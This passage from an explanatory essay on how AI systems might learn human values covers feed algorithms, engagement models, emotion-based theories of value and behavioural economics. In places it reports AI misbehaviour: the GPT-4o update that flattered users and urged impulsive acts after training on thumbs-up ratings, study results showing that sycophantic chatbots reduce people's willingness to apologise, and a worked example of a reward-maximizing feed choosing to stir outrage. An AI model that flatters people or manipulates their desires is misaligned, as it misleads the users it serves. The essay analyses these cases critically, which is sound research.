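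Replies may be a large part of the problem. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to each user. Users tended to follow accounts that expressed their own values (average correlation 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted from among the available posts correlated negatively with the user's own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

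People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and those that Democrats replied to conflicted with their values on average. Replies made up only 7% of engagement, but according to weights that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could count a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that rate, 7 replies outweigh 93 likes by two to one. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people reply to posts they object to, the algorithm shows them more such posts, and they reply again. The algorithm would then be treating objections as interest and causing more of them. The data fit this account, but the researchers have not tested it causally, and their records of individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

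### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also ranked posts by whether users said they wanted to see them. For each user, they scored the roughly 20 posts the user had rated as 1 if the user wanted to see such posts, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. Compared with the engagement ranking, this list had less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, both in the posts and in readers' reactions to them. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

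However, the hostility fell unevenly. The new list contained fewer posts from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the opponents as before. Its effect on how readers felt about the two sides did not differ significantly from the engagement ranking's. Asking people what they want seems to have reduced only the hostility they dislike.

In earlier research on Facebook, Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group. Political favouritism may therefore be more deliberate than other kinds, and if so, a designer cannot dismiss it as a reflex that people would disown if they thought about it. The small pool of posts could also explain the political result. The algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement, so the pool may have contained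 few civil posts from opponents.

The researchers avoided the drawback by breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility. This greatly reduced attacks on opponents without showing people more posts from their own side. But the preference for civility came from the researchers, since the users had rated the tied posts equally.

### Why more engagement can mean less welfare

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that the problem would remain even if a platform cared only about its users' welfare, as long as it judged welfare by engagement. Advertising, which earns platforms more when people stay longer, is therefore not the only cause. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

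Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each post has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user continues to the next post without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The reflective self gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post it still wants more with probability q. For each post, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

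On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) posts and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) posts, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. This leads to:

Posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self can foresee all this, and stays away altogether if the net benefit would be negative. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants ten posts per visit:

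| Moreishness (p) | Posts seen per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform gradually made its content more moreish, visits would nearly triple in length, and the platform would take this as a sign of success until the user suddenly quit. If it could adjust only p, the setting with the longest visits would leave the user with no benefit. But if p were 0 and the reflective self stayed interested for 29 posts instead of ten, the visit would be just as long and worth 58. The platform cannot use visit length to tell these cases apart.

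Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish, meaning that it appeals more to impulse, or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per post. The second can happen even when the user isn't acting on impulse, as when someone sits through a long series of instructional videos because nobody offered them a short one. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, in which case a moderate amount of it is best for the user.

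They recommend surveys as a check. If people say they wanted to see 10 posts but saw 29, the 19 extra posts imply that p is 0.95. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform should not simply minimize regretted time, though, because people who never visit have no regretted time. The model shows how misreading could arise, but it does not estimate how common it is. It also makes the normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count.

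### One signal the designer trusts

Survey answers are scarce compared with clicks, so it would help if a few explicit answers could show how to interpret users' other behaviour. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried this with millions of Twitter users in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. Users could press "See less often" on notifications about posts. The researchers assumed that nobody presses this button on a notification they value, and used those presses to infer what other behaviour meant.

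For example, suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they do not value. If they press it on 1% of the notifications they click on, then half of those were not valued. If they press it on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, then a tenth of those were not valued. A reply is therefore better evidence of value than a click.

The method depends on getting the order of events right. People often open a notification to find out what it is, and only then decide that they don't want it. The researchers' first full version ignored this, and estimated that a clicked notification had only a 32% chance of being valued, below the 50% they had assumed for notifications in general. When they accounted for how opening a notification makes people more likely to press the button, the estimate rose to 65%, and the estimate for replies was 93%.

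This shows that one trusted signal can be used to interpret many ambiguous ones in a way that looks sensible. The researchers checked whether the estimates were plausible, but not whether people were better off with notifications chosen this way. The figure for replies is hard to reconcile with the later evidence that many replies on X are objections. People who want to argue with a post may not want to see less of it, at least while they are angry, and the method would then count their anger as approval.

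Asking people which options they want to have available may help with temptation. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) considers people who can limit their own options in advance, such as someone who would rather have only salad in the house than salad and chips. An observer who assumes they are rational cannot learn this preference from what they eat when both are available, but can learn it by asking them to compare whole menus. This works if they foresee their own temptation, as Beth did when she walked the long way round the donut shop. A feed could similarly ask people in the morning which kinds of posts to block that evening.

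### How approval taught chatbots to flatter

Chatbots constantly get explicit feedback, but it can still mislead. If most people prefer flattery to candour, a reward model learns to favour flattery, just as it can learn to favour long answers. A user's thumbs-up carries an additional risk because it comes from the person the chatbot has just praised. Researchers call the resulting excessive agreement and flattery "sycophancy".

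On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of people then using ChatGPT each week as about 500 million.

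OpenAI blamed several changes it had made together. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had helped limit flattery, and that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations strengthened the effect. In a passage quoted by software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

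An extra reward can make a flattering answer win even when the main reward is higher for a candid one. Suppose the main reward is 1 point higher for the candid answer, and a thumbs-up reward is 3 points higher for the flattering answer. If the thumbs-up reward has a weight of 0.2, the candid answer wins by 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. Raising only the weight, to 0.5, makes the flattering answer win by 0.5.

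OpenAI had no test aimed at sycophancy. Some of its testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but the company released it because users in a trial had responded well. OpenAI relied on users' immediate approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked, so the trial could not expose the fault in the training. This explanation is the company's own, and outsiders cannot check it by rerunning the training because they don't have the thumbs-up data.

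### What flattery does to users

The GPT-4o case shows a company misreading approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that flattery also changes the people who receive it. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top-voted comment on every post said the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. These tests ran from March to August 2025, so later models may do better or worse.

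The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified, and randomly assigned people to the two versions.

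People who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves as more in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes, at about 2 points and 1.3 points respectively. The flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be one reason for these effects.

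In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9% higher for quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and said they were more likely to use it again. They described the flattering and critical chatbots as objective equally often.

The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the difference between the groups must come from the chatbot, but flattery may not explain all of it. The other chatbot had instructions to find fault, and there was no neutral version, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people feel guilty. Nobody knew who was in the wrong in the real conflicts, and some people whom the critical chatbot persuaded to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not what they went on to do.

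Even so, the results show a limit to asking people what they want. A survey could expose the mistake on Twitter because users said they did not want the political posts the algorithm picked for them, but the people in these experiments rated the flattering chatbot higher when asked directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people might change their minds if they could see that a chatbot was flattering them, just as they stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

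### When a system overrides a preference

Armstrong and Mindermann define the difference between a system that serves people's preferences and one that overrides them, using the same planners and reward functions as in their impossibility theorem. They imagine a system that can either leave a person alone or make them pursue a different goal that the system chooses. Drugs and brain surgery would be extreme ways of doing this, and manipulative advertising would be a mild one.

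A system's action overrides a person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret, meaning they get much less reward than the system could have got them. In the table for the two selves, the reflective self gets a benefit of 20 from content with no moreishness and 1 from content with a moreishness of 0.95. Choosing the second has a regret of 19, so by this definition the platform overrides the user's preferences, even though nobody forces the user to scroll.

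That verdict depends on using the reflective self's rewards. Someone could instead say that the user wants to scroll whenever the content is moreish and scrolls for that reason, in which case the regret is zero and the platform has done nothing wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, with and without the system's interference. Their definition starts from a planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour, and they prove that any reward function can be part of such a pair. A system therefore cannot use the definition to detect its own manipulation of someone without prior information about what that person wants.

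Uncertainty about what a person wants may even give a system an incentive to manipulate them. Suppose a news feed assigns a 95% chance to a reader wanting to be well informed, and a 5% chance to a reader who has been stirred into outrage really wanting outrage. Informing the reader is worth 10 in either case. Outrage is worth 2 in the first case but 300 in the second, because it is so easy to supply. Its expected value is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 300 = 16.9, which is more than 10, so a feed that maximizes expected reward will choose outrage. Because the system can influence what the reader wants, maximizing reward favors creating desires that are easy to satisfy.

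The definition also counts some inaction as overriding, because a system has high regret if it lets people make their usual mistakes when it could have prevented them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it does not capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination. Suppose the assistant could get the person to accept the $110 bet by telling them stories about winners. If the person cares only about dollars, keeping quiet costs them $5 on average each time they refuse. If they really do mind losses twice as much as they enjoy gains, the stories lead them into a bet worth −$45 to them. In both cases, the assistant would see the person refuse before the stories and accept after them.

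## Theories on which emotions make up human values

If behaviour cannot show whether a system has served someone's preferences or replaced them, designers need another source of information about what the person values. Some researchers look to emotions such as fear, love and grief, which they think make up a person's values rather than just providing evidence of them. A designer who agreed would try to learn how a person feels about things instead of looking for the reward function that best explains their choices.

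Psychologists ask what goes on in someone who values a thing, such as a parent who values their child's safety. Philosophers also ask what makes a thing valuable, whether or not anybody values it. These questions are separate, because emotion could be essential to the parent's concern even if the child's safety would be just as valuable without that emotion. An assistant that serves a particular person mainly needs to answer the first question, but the second affects whether a feeling can be mistaken, and so whether the assistant should ever set it aside.

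### Concepts with feelings attached

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) objects that economists treat preferences as a black box, looking at what a person picks but not why. In a task called "Less Is More", a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and gets the treats on the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, and so get two, although they understand the rule. A reward function fitted to their choices would rank two treats above five, though the children surely want five.

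Sotala's alternative uses the distinction in reinforcement learning between immediate reward and the value of a situation, which is an estimate of future reward. Evolution has made things such as food and play rewarding to people, and each person's brain learns which situations lead to them. The brain groups similar situations under concepts, and Sotala suggests that it records the value of each concept at least partly as a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. These concepts are the person's values, and they can outlast the rewards that produced them. For example, someone who took up cooking to win a parent's praise may still love it after the praise has stopped.

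Feelings do seem to spread between concepts in roughly this way. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later become anxious about any occasion on which somebody might suggest one. A standard learning rule has the same effect. After each step from a situation s to the next situation s′, the learner corrects its estimate V:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward received in moving from s to s′, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how fast the estimate changes. If s′ is frightening, s becomes slightly frightening too. The rule can also remove a fear. Suppose a bite has left someone with a value of −10 for meeting a dog, α is 0.2, and each later meeting is harmless and brings a reward of 0. Each meeting removes a fifth of the remaining fear, so the value is about −1.1 after ten meetings. But someone who crosses the road to avoid dogs never has these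 meetings, so their estimate stays at −10.

A system built on this theory would have to represent a person's sources of reward, their concepts, and the feeling attached to each concept in different circumstances. For example, food appeals more to a person when they are hungry. The system would use this information to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would simulate how rewarding the person would find living with it. It would also judge its own actions this way, so it would not rewrite the person's brain to make them happier if their present values opposed that.

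On Sotala's theory, a person's values can differ sharply from a reward fitted to their choices. A reward fitted to a year of smoking would assign cigarettes a high value, but Sotala's map could also contain a strong dislike of being a smoker. Neuroscientists distinguish "wanting", which is close to craving, from "liking", and have found that some interventions change one without the other. Sotala mainly counts liking as part of a person's values, because wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, but it is also a normative assumption, since both processes occur in the brain and nothing about either identifies it as the person's values.

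The theory is also ambiguous because estimates of future reward can be wrong. The person who avoids dogs feels −10 about meeting one, but would find most meetings harmless. Sotala identifies values with present feelings, yet his system would use simulated rewards when it was unsure. These standards conflict whenever a person's feelings are wrong about the reward, and a designer would have to choose which to follow.

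### Emotions shared with other mammals

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. Its account of mammalian values relies on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who described seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. In this account, emotions are the foundation of human values, and thought and culture build on them.

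*Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) offers another division, which adds a category for human elaborations of mammalian rewards, such as storytelling and gift giving. The paper describes the idea that human values are fundamentally grounded in emotions only as "possible".

A learning system would use the emotional systems as a starting point. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family's pet is nutritious but does not understand what the pet means to them. A robot that started by assuming that mammals form bonds of care would need fewer examples to learn not to cook the pet. In Bayesian terms, the emotional systems help determine the prior, the probability of each set of values before the learning system has seen any behaviour.

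The target is still a set of values inferred from behaviour, so it would differ from an ordinary fitted reward mainly when data were scarce or several accounts explained the behaviour equally well. When several accounts fit equally well, the prior decides between them however much data the system has. It could assign a very low probability to the absurd account that parents want to harm their children but always fail, which would supply one of the normative assumptions the impossibility theorem requires. However, the prior would not settle the case of the declined bet, because knowing that all mammals feel fear doesn't show whether this person's fear of losing belongs in their reward function or their planner.

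### Valence as motivation

Byrnes (2023) argues in *Valence & Normativity* that everything people want or value is built from valence, a signal that the brain attaches to each thought. If the thought "I'm going to get up" has positive valence, it persists and the person probably gets up. If its valence is negative, another thought replaces it. Valence in this sense measures motivation rather than pleasure. Walking upstairs to fetch a sweater may be unpleasant, but the thought of fetching it can still have positive valence for someone who is cold.

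Byrnes traces all valence back to innate drives. These include drives that make pain bad and eating good when one is hungry, and social drives related to compassion, guilt and revenge. Learning then passes valence from one thought to another, much as in Sotala's theory. But because valence belongs to thoughts, the same event can have a different valence depending on what the person pays attention to.

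Byrnes treats the valence of a thought as roughly a weighted sum of the valences of its parts. Suppose keeping a New Year's resolution has a valence of +3 for someone, and a loud, cold gym has a valence of −4. If the resolution gets 70% of their attention, going to the gym has a valence of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.9, and they go. If the noise and cold get 70%, the valence is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.9, and they stay at home. A learning system would therefore have to represent both the options and how people think about them. It would also affect the valences it was measuring, because an assistant that described the coin toss as "a bet with good odds" would direct attention away from the possible loss.

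Because valence in this sense is whatever moves people to act, a system that added it up at the moment of choice would produce much the same ranking as one fitted to choices. It would infer that a smoker who lights a cigarette wants to smoke. The theory differs from fitting to choices only because people also have thoughts about themselves. The idea of smoking may have positive valence for the smoker, while the idea of being someone who craves cigarettes has negative valence. Psychologists call such an urge "ego-dystonic", meaning that the person disowns it.

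Byrnes prefers to use "values" for whatever people say when asked about their values, and does not conclude that the disapproving thought reveals the smoker's true values. Saying "I care about my family" is itself an action, and its valence depends heavily on how the speaker will look to others and to themselves. Stated values therefore tend to be flattering, and may have little influence on behaviour. A designer could target either desires or stated values. Byrnes's account explains why the two differ but gives no reason to prefer one.

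*Values, Valence, and Alignment* turns a related idea into a formula. In this post, separate control systems in the brain each assign a valence to the world as the person perceives it, and a function A combines them:

H(x) = A(v₁(x), v₂(x), …)

The person prefers x to y if H(x) is higher than H(y). The post presents this as a sketch that depends on future neuroscience, but argues that measuring valence would replace a philosophical problem with a scientific one. This is doubtful. Suppose the smoker's craving contributes +3 and their dislike of being a smoker −2. If A weights them equally, the total is +1 in favour of smoking, but if the dislike counts double, the total is −1. A scan might reveal which weights the brain uses when the person lights a cigarette, but it could not show that an assistant should use the same ones.

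Even an accurate feeling may track something other than what the person cares about. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, argues that valence represents adaptive value, against the theory that it is a command such as "more of this!". If he is right, pleasure can misrepresent its object, as when something sweet turns out to be harmful. But a feeling that correctly represents what is good for survival and reproduction could still be a poor guide to the values of someone who does not want children.

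### Reward as evidence about values

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, also start from reward signals in the brain, but treat them as evidence about values rather than as the values themselves. They compare values to Harry Potter, who isn't real but whom readers can still learn about because the books describe a consistent boy. In their view, a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of valuations explains many of their reward signals. They acknowledge that this is an empirical claim and that people's signals may not be consistent enough.

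In simplified form, a learning system would try to separate each signal into two parts:

reward signal = value of the situation + interference

This separation allows people to be wrong about what they value. Someone may believe they want power, whatever it takes, then feel unexpectedly squeamish about hurting others to get it. If they would always have felt this way, they have learned something about their values. If ageing or pregnancy changes their reward signals over a long period, their values may have changed. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush differently, comparing it to half a television screen suddenly turning blue, which viewers attribute to a fault in the television and not to what it is showing. A system with this target would not supply the drug, even if the person repeatedly chose it and it produced more reward than anything else.

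One commenter on the post objects that some people say of a drug, "I like it, it's awesome", and thinks people call the rush interference only when the idea of themselves taking the drug feels bad. If so, the theory relies on the same kind of self-assessment that Byrnes describes. Another familiar difficulty is that the signal can be divided in more than one way. The rush could be interference, or it could show what the person always wanted, which would make their ordinary contentment the interference. Wentworth and Lorell prefer whichever account describes the signals most compactly. That may work for a single rush, but after years of daily use the most compact account might include a taste for the drug.

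In a later post, *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth suggests that people can find out what they value by imagining things and noticing how much yearning, or "yumminess", they feel. He distinguishes this from "Goodness", the messages a society spreads about what its members should value. He adds that a person's values are the things that cause the yearning, not the yearning itself, so producing the feeling artificially would not satisfy those values.

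A commenter replies that they find the prospect of taking groceries to a sick friend mostly annoying but firmly endorse helping sick friends as a value. Wentworth could answer that the commenter yearns for the friend's recovery and that the shopping is only a means to it. But many people keep promises and pay debts without yearning for the result, so either they don't value doing these things or people can value things without yearning for them.

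### Judging, perceiving and meriting

Nussbaum, in *Emotions as Judgments of Value*, argues that an emotion involves a judgment that something beyond one's full control matters to one's own well-being. Her main example is her grief for her mother. On this view, to grieve is to recognize that someone central to one's life is gone. Philosophy Talk's *Emotions, Judgments, and Mattering* objects that judging that one has been wronged might cause anger but doesn't seem to be the same as being angry.

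The main alternative treats emotions as perceptions. *Emotion and Perception* (Tappolet, 2016) defends this view against judgement theories. Kurth, Crosby and Basse explain it in *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?* with the example of maggot-infested meat. Someone who feels disgust perceives the meat as disgusting, much as someone who looks at it perceives its colour. Perceptions can also persist when we know they are wrong, as when two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after we have measured them.

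Both theories treat emotion as a way of recognizing value, not as part of what value is, so an emotion can be mistaken, just as a judgement or a perception can. If Nussbaum is right, a learning system would have to represent what an emotion is about and how important that is to the person, then check any factual beliefs behind the emotion. If someone is angry because they wrongly believe that a colleague insulted them, the system should not help them take revenge. If Tappolet is right, the system should treat emotions more like readings from an instrument that is usually reliable but sometimes misleading.

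The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson are associated with a third approach, which defines value partly in terms of emotion. To call something shameful is to say that shame is a fitting response to it, and to call something enviable is to say that envy is. People can feel ashamed of things that are not shameful, so their actual feelings do not determine what is shameful. D'Arms and Jacobson also distinguish fitting emotions from useful or morally good ones. If a generous but touchy friend stops giving presents to anyone who envies his wealth, you have a good reason not to envy him, but his wealth is no less enviable.

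A theory of this kind can allow different people to respond differently. In *Values Compared*, Rabinowicz develops the idea that comparing the value of two things means asking which preferences a person must have and which they merely may have. He then considers appropriate emotions in place of preferences. In the case of the declined bet, more than one level of concern about losing $100 might be fitting. If people could reasonably count a lost dollar as anything from 1 to 1.5 times as important as a gained one, both accepting and refusing would be reasonable, because the two choices are equally good at a weight of 1.1. The assistant should follow the person's own feelings within that range, but could question a weight of 20.

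Feelings might also help distinguish someone with strong preferences from someone who merely chooses carefully, which choices alone cannot do. In *Affect, desire and interpretation*, Williams (2023) proposes that felt valence, or how good or bad an experience feels, is among the facts that determine what people desire, and uses it to explain how desires can be compared between people. If two people make identical choices but a loss distresses one of them far more, a system that tries to learn desires as Williams understands them could take the difference into account. It would still need to measure distress on a common scale.

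### Four hard cases

Someone standing on a glass floor at the top of a tower may be terrified even though they know it is safe. A judgement theorist has to explain how this person can judge the floor to be both safe and dangerous. A perceptual theorist can compare the fear to an optical illusion, and a fitting-emotion theorist can say that the fear is unfitting because there is no danger. In Sotala's map, the floor has a strong negative feeling attached to it, at least until enough visits remove it.

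Even an unfitting fear can change how good an experience will be. An assistant planning this person's holiday should not conclude that they are likely to fall, but the fear is good evidence that the visit will be frightening, and most people care about that too. An assistant that ignored the fear because it was unfitting could book them a miserable afternoon. The same applies to the coin toss if the person would lie awake worrying about it.

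Emotions that a person disowns are harder for these theories to handle. Someone raised with strict rules about purity may still feel disgust at sharing a cup with an outsider years after rejecting those rules. Sotala's map would contain the disgust and probably the person's dislike of their own prejudice, but the relative strength of the two feelings is a poor way to decide between them. Wentworth's test seems to give a worse answer, because it may count the disgust as one of the person's values even though they wish they didn't feel it. In the discussion of his post, he accepts that a message from society becomes part of a person's actual values once it triggers their feelings directly.

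An AI system that treats unpleasant feelings as things to remove might give a bereaved person a drug to stop the grief, or discourage people from forming close attachments. Many people would refuse both. Nussbaum can explain why, since on her view someone who lost the grief but remembered the death would no longer recognize how much the person mattered. For Sarma and Hay, the emotional system that produces grief also drives mammals to form relationships, so a designer could not treat grief as a fault separate from love. More grief isn't necessarily better, though, and someone who cannot eat or work after several years may reasonably want help while still wanting to miss the person they lost.

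Finally, suppose a drug makes someone feel that their life is going wonderfully although nothing in it has changed. If values were only feelings, the drug would completely satisfy that person's values, but none of the main theories requires this conclusion. Sotala's system would first check whether the person would approve of taking the drug, given their present values. For Nussbaum, the drug would produce false judgements, and for Wentworth and Lorell it would produce unreliable evidence.

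The answer is less clear when the drug is an antidepressant. Someone with depression may feel nothing for friends they used to love, then feel affection again after treatment. Most people would say the drug had repaired the screen, to use Wentworth and Lorell's comparison, and that the illness had been the interference. Yet both drugs change feelings without changing circumstances. To treat them differently, a system needs to know what the person's feelings are like when they work properly, and it cannot learn this just by measuring them before and after.

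### Counting only fitting or endorsed emotions

A natural response to these cases is to count only some emotions. One version holds that only fitting emotions reveal or determine what matters, which excludes fear of the glass floor. But that fear is unfitting because the floor is strong enough to hold people, and engineers can establish this without consulting anyone's feelings. In this case, then, the restriction relies on a standard from outside emotion.

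There is no similar measurement for grief or for the fear of losing $100. People can agree on the odds of the bet and still disagree about how much a loss should trouble someone. A designer who calls strong fear unfitting because the bet is worth $5 on average has already decided that only the average matters. A defender of fitting emotions could reply that people can check an emotion against their other emotions. For example, someone who fears the bet might notice that they never mind losing $100 on a holiday. This avoids an outside standard, but the result depends on which emotions people use to correct the others.

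The other version counts the emotions that people endorse. It handles the disgust well, but can go wrong when people have learned to disapprove of themselves. Wentworth gives the example of a gay man who is attracted to men but feels ashamed of it because his society condemns it. If he has accepted his society's view, he will endorse the shame and disown the attraction. An assistant that followed his endorsement would help him suppress what he wants. Byrnes's theory suggests that such cases will be common, because thoughts about ourselves are especially sensitive to what others approve of.

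Endorsement may itself be emotional. According to Byrnes, people evaluate their desires with further thoughts that have valences of their own. He doubts that continued reflection would lead to a single answer, because coming to like a particular way of thinking changes how a person evaluates everything afterwards. Two people with the same feelings could therefore reach different conclusions by considering the same questions in a different order. If endorsement is just another feeling, a designer needs a reason to give it authority over the feeling it evaluates, but if it is something more, human values do not consist only of emotions.

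### The evidence from psychology and neuroscience

There is good evidence that feelings influence choices. Sotala cites a study in which teenagers' feelings about images of health-related behaviour predicted how often they engaged in it, and a survey in which Americans' emotional associations with nuclear power predicted their support for it. These correlations would be expected whether feelings make up values, are evidence about them, or distort them. Sotala also notes that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, which his theory would not have predicted.

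Researchers dispute the biology behind mammalian values. Panksepp held that evolution gave mammals seven basic emotional systems, whereas the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people largely construct emotions from social experience. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) report Barrett's concern that much existing work may rest on questionable interpretations and unreliable methods. They propose an organized effort to repeat the most important studies before anyone relies on them to design AI. If Barrett is right, an AI that started with Panksepp's seven emotions might have the wrong categories, although it could still learn from what people feel.

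The best-known evidence that people need emotion to make decisions comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. He studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, part of the frontal lobes. One patient, whom he called Elliot, remained intelligent after surgery for a brain tumour but felt little emotion and made disastrous decisions about work and money. Damasio proposed that bodily feelings learned from experience, which he called somatic markers, normally steer people away from bad options.

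In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested patients like Elliot with a gambling task in which players draw cards from four decks. Cards from two of the decks win $100 each, but occasional large penalties mean that players lose $250 overall for every ten cards. Cards from the other two win only $50 each, but the penalties are smaller, so players gain $250 for every ten cards. Healthy people gradually moved to the better decks, while the patients kept choosing the worse ones. In a 1997 experiment, healthy players began to sweat slightly when about to choose from a bad deck, and started to avoid those decks, before they could explain why. The patients did not develop this sweating response, and some kept choosing badly even after they had worked out which decks were bad.

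Later experiments weakened this interpretation. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well could nearly always report which decks were better. Their choices may therefore have depended on conscious knowledge rather than on bodily signals that came before it. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks pay well at first and impose their penalties later, so players have to abandon an early preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients may have trouble changing a learned preference rather than lack a feeling that warns them.

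Even if Damasio's explanation is correct, the gambling results don't show that emotions are values. The patients were apparently trying to win money, like everyone else, and were bad at it. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, their reward function was intact and their planner was damaged. The claim that emotions are values fits Elliot's history somewhat better. According to Damasio, he described the ruin of his life calmly, as if he were a spectator, and said that things which had once moved him no longer did. An observer could reasonably conclude that he had stopped caring about some of them, but he may still have cared without being able to feel it.

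## Deciding which biases are mistakes

A designer can't tell from choices or feelings alone whether a bias is a mistake, and so needs another test. Economists needed one before AI researchers did. They had long used people's choices to judge whether a policy made them better off, but experiments showed that choices can change with the wording of a question or the order of a menu. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have since proposed several ways of deciding which choices to trust.

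### Discarding choices made in confusion

A popular test is to ask what someone would choose if they were well informed and thinking clearly. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Nobody has ever chosen under those conditions, so whoever applies the test has to guess what the person would have chosen.

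In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a more cautious version that relies on choices people actually make. They separate the options from the conditions that affect a choice but should not matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf, such as the order of a list or a number the person has just heard. If the person never picks y when x is available, whatever the conditions, the rule counts x as better for that person than y. If the person's choices conflict, the rule leaves the two unranked.

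To reduce these conflicts, Bernheim and Rangel discard "suspect" choices, in which the person misunderstood the options, for example by overlooking something, forgetting a relevant fact or wrongly predicting what would follow. Evidence of the misunderstanding must come from something other than the choice itself. Suppose someone picks x after hearing a description of the options, but picks y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should discard the choice of y and trust the choice of x.

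Under one definition, a mistake is a suspect choice that the person's other, non-suspect choices contradict. An example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know traffic comes from the right. When they notice the traffic, they wait for it to pass.

Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the refusal of the bet is suspect if the person misheard the odds. If they understood the bet, the refusal counts, even if loss aversion caused it. But suppose the person has $10,000 and refuses an even chance of gaining $110 or losing $100, then accepts when the assistant describes the same bet as an even chance of ending up with $10,110 or $9,900. They understood both descriptions, so both choices count, and the rule doesn't determine which one the assistant should follow.

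The assistant could ask the person which of the two choices to follow. Bernheim and Rangel object that the answer is just another choice, and we would also need a reason to rank it above the others. Suppose someone orders salad for next week but wants cake when the day comes. If we ask them in advance, they may tell us to ignore the later wish, but they answer without cake in front of them. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it avoids temptation, while others would trust the later one because the person fully appreciates the cake only at that point. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice cannot settle which one to follow.

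### Is there a rational person inside?

Other economists go further and try to work out what people would choose without their biases. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. The economists propose estimating how far the patient overweights losses and misjudges probabilities, then recalculating the best treatment with both distortions removed. An assistant could do the same with the declined bet by estimating that the person gives losses a weight of 2, replacing the 2 with a 1, and accepting the bet.

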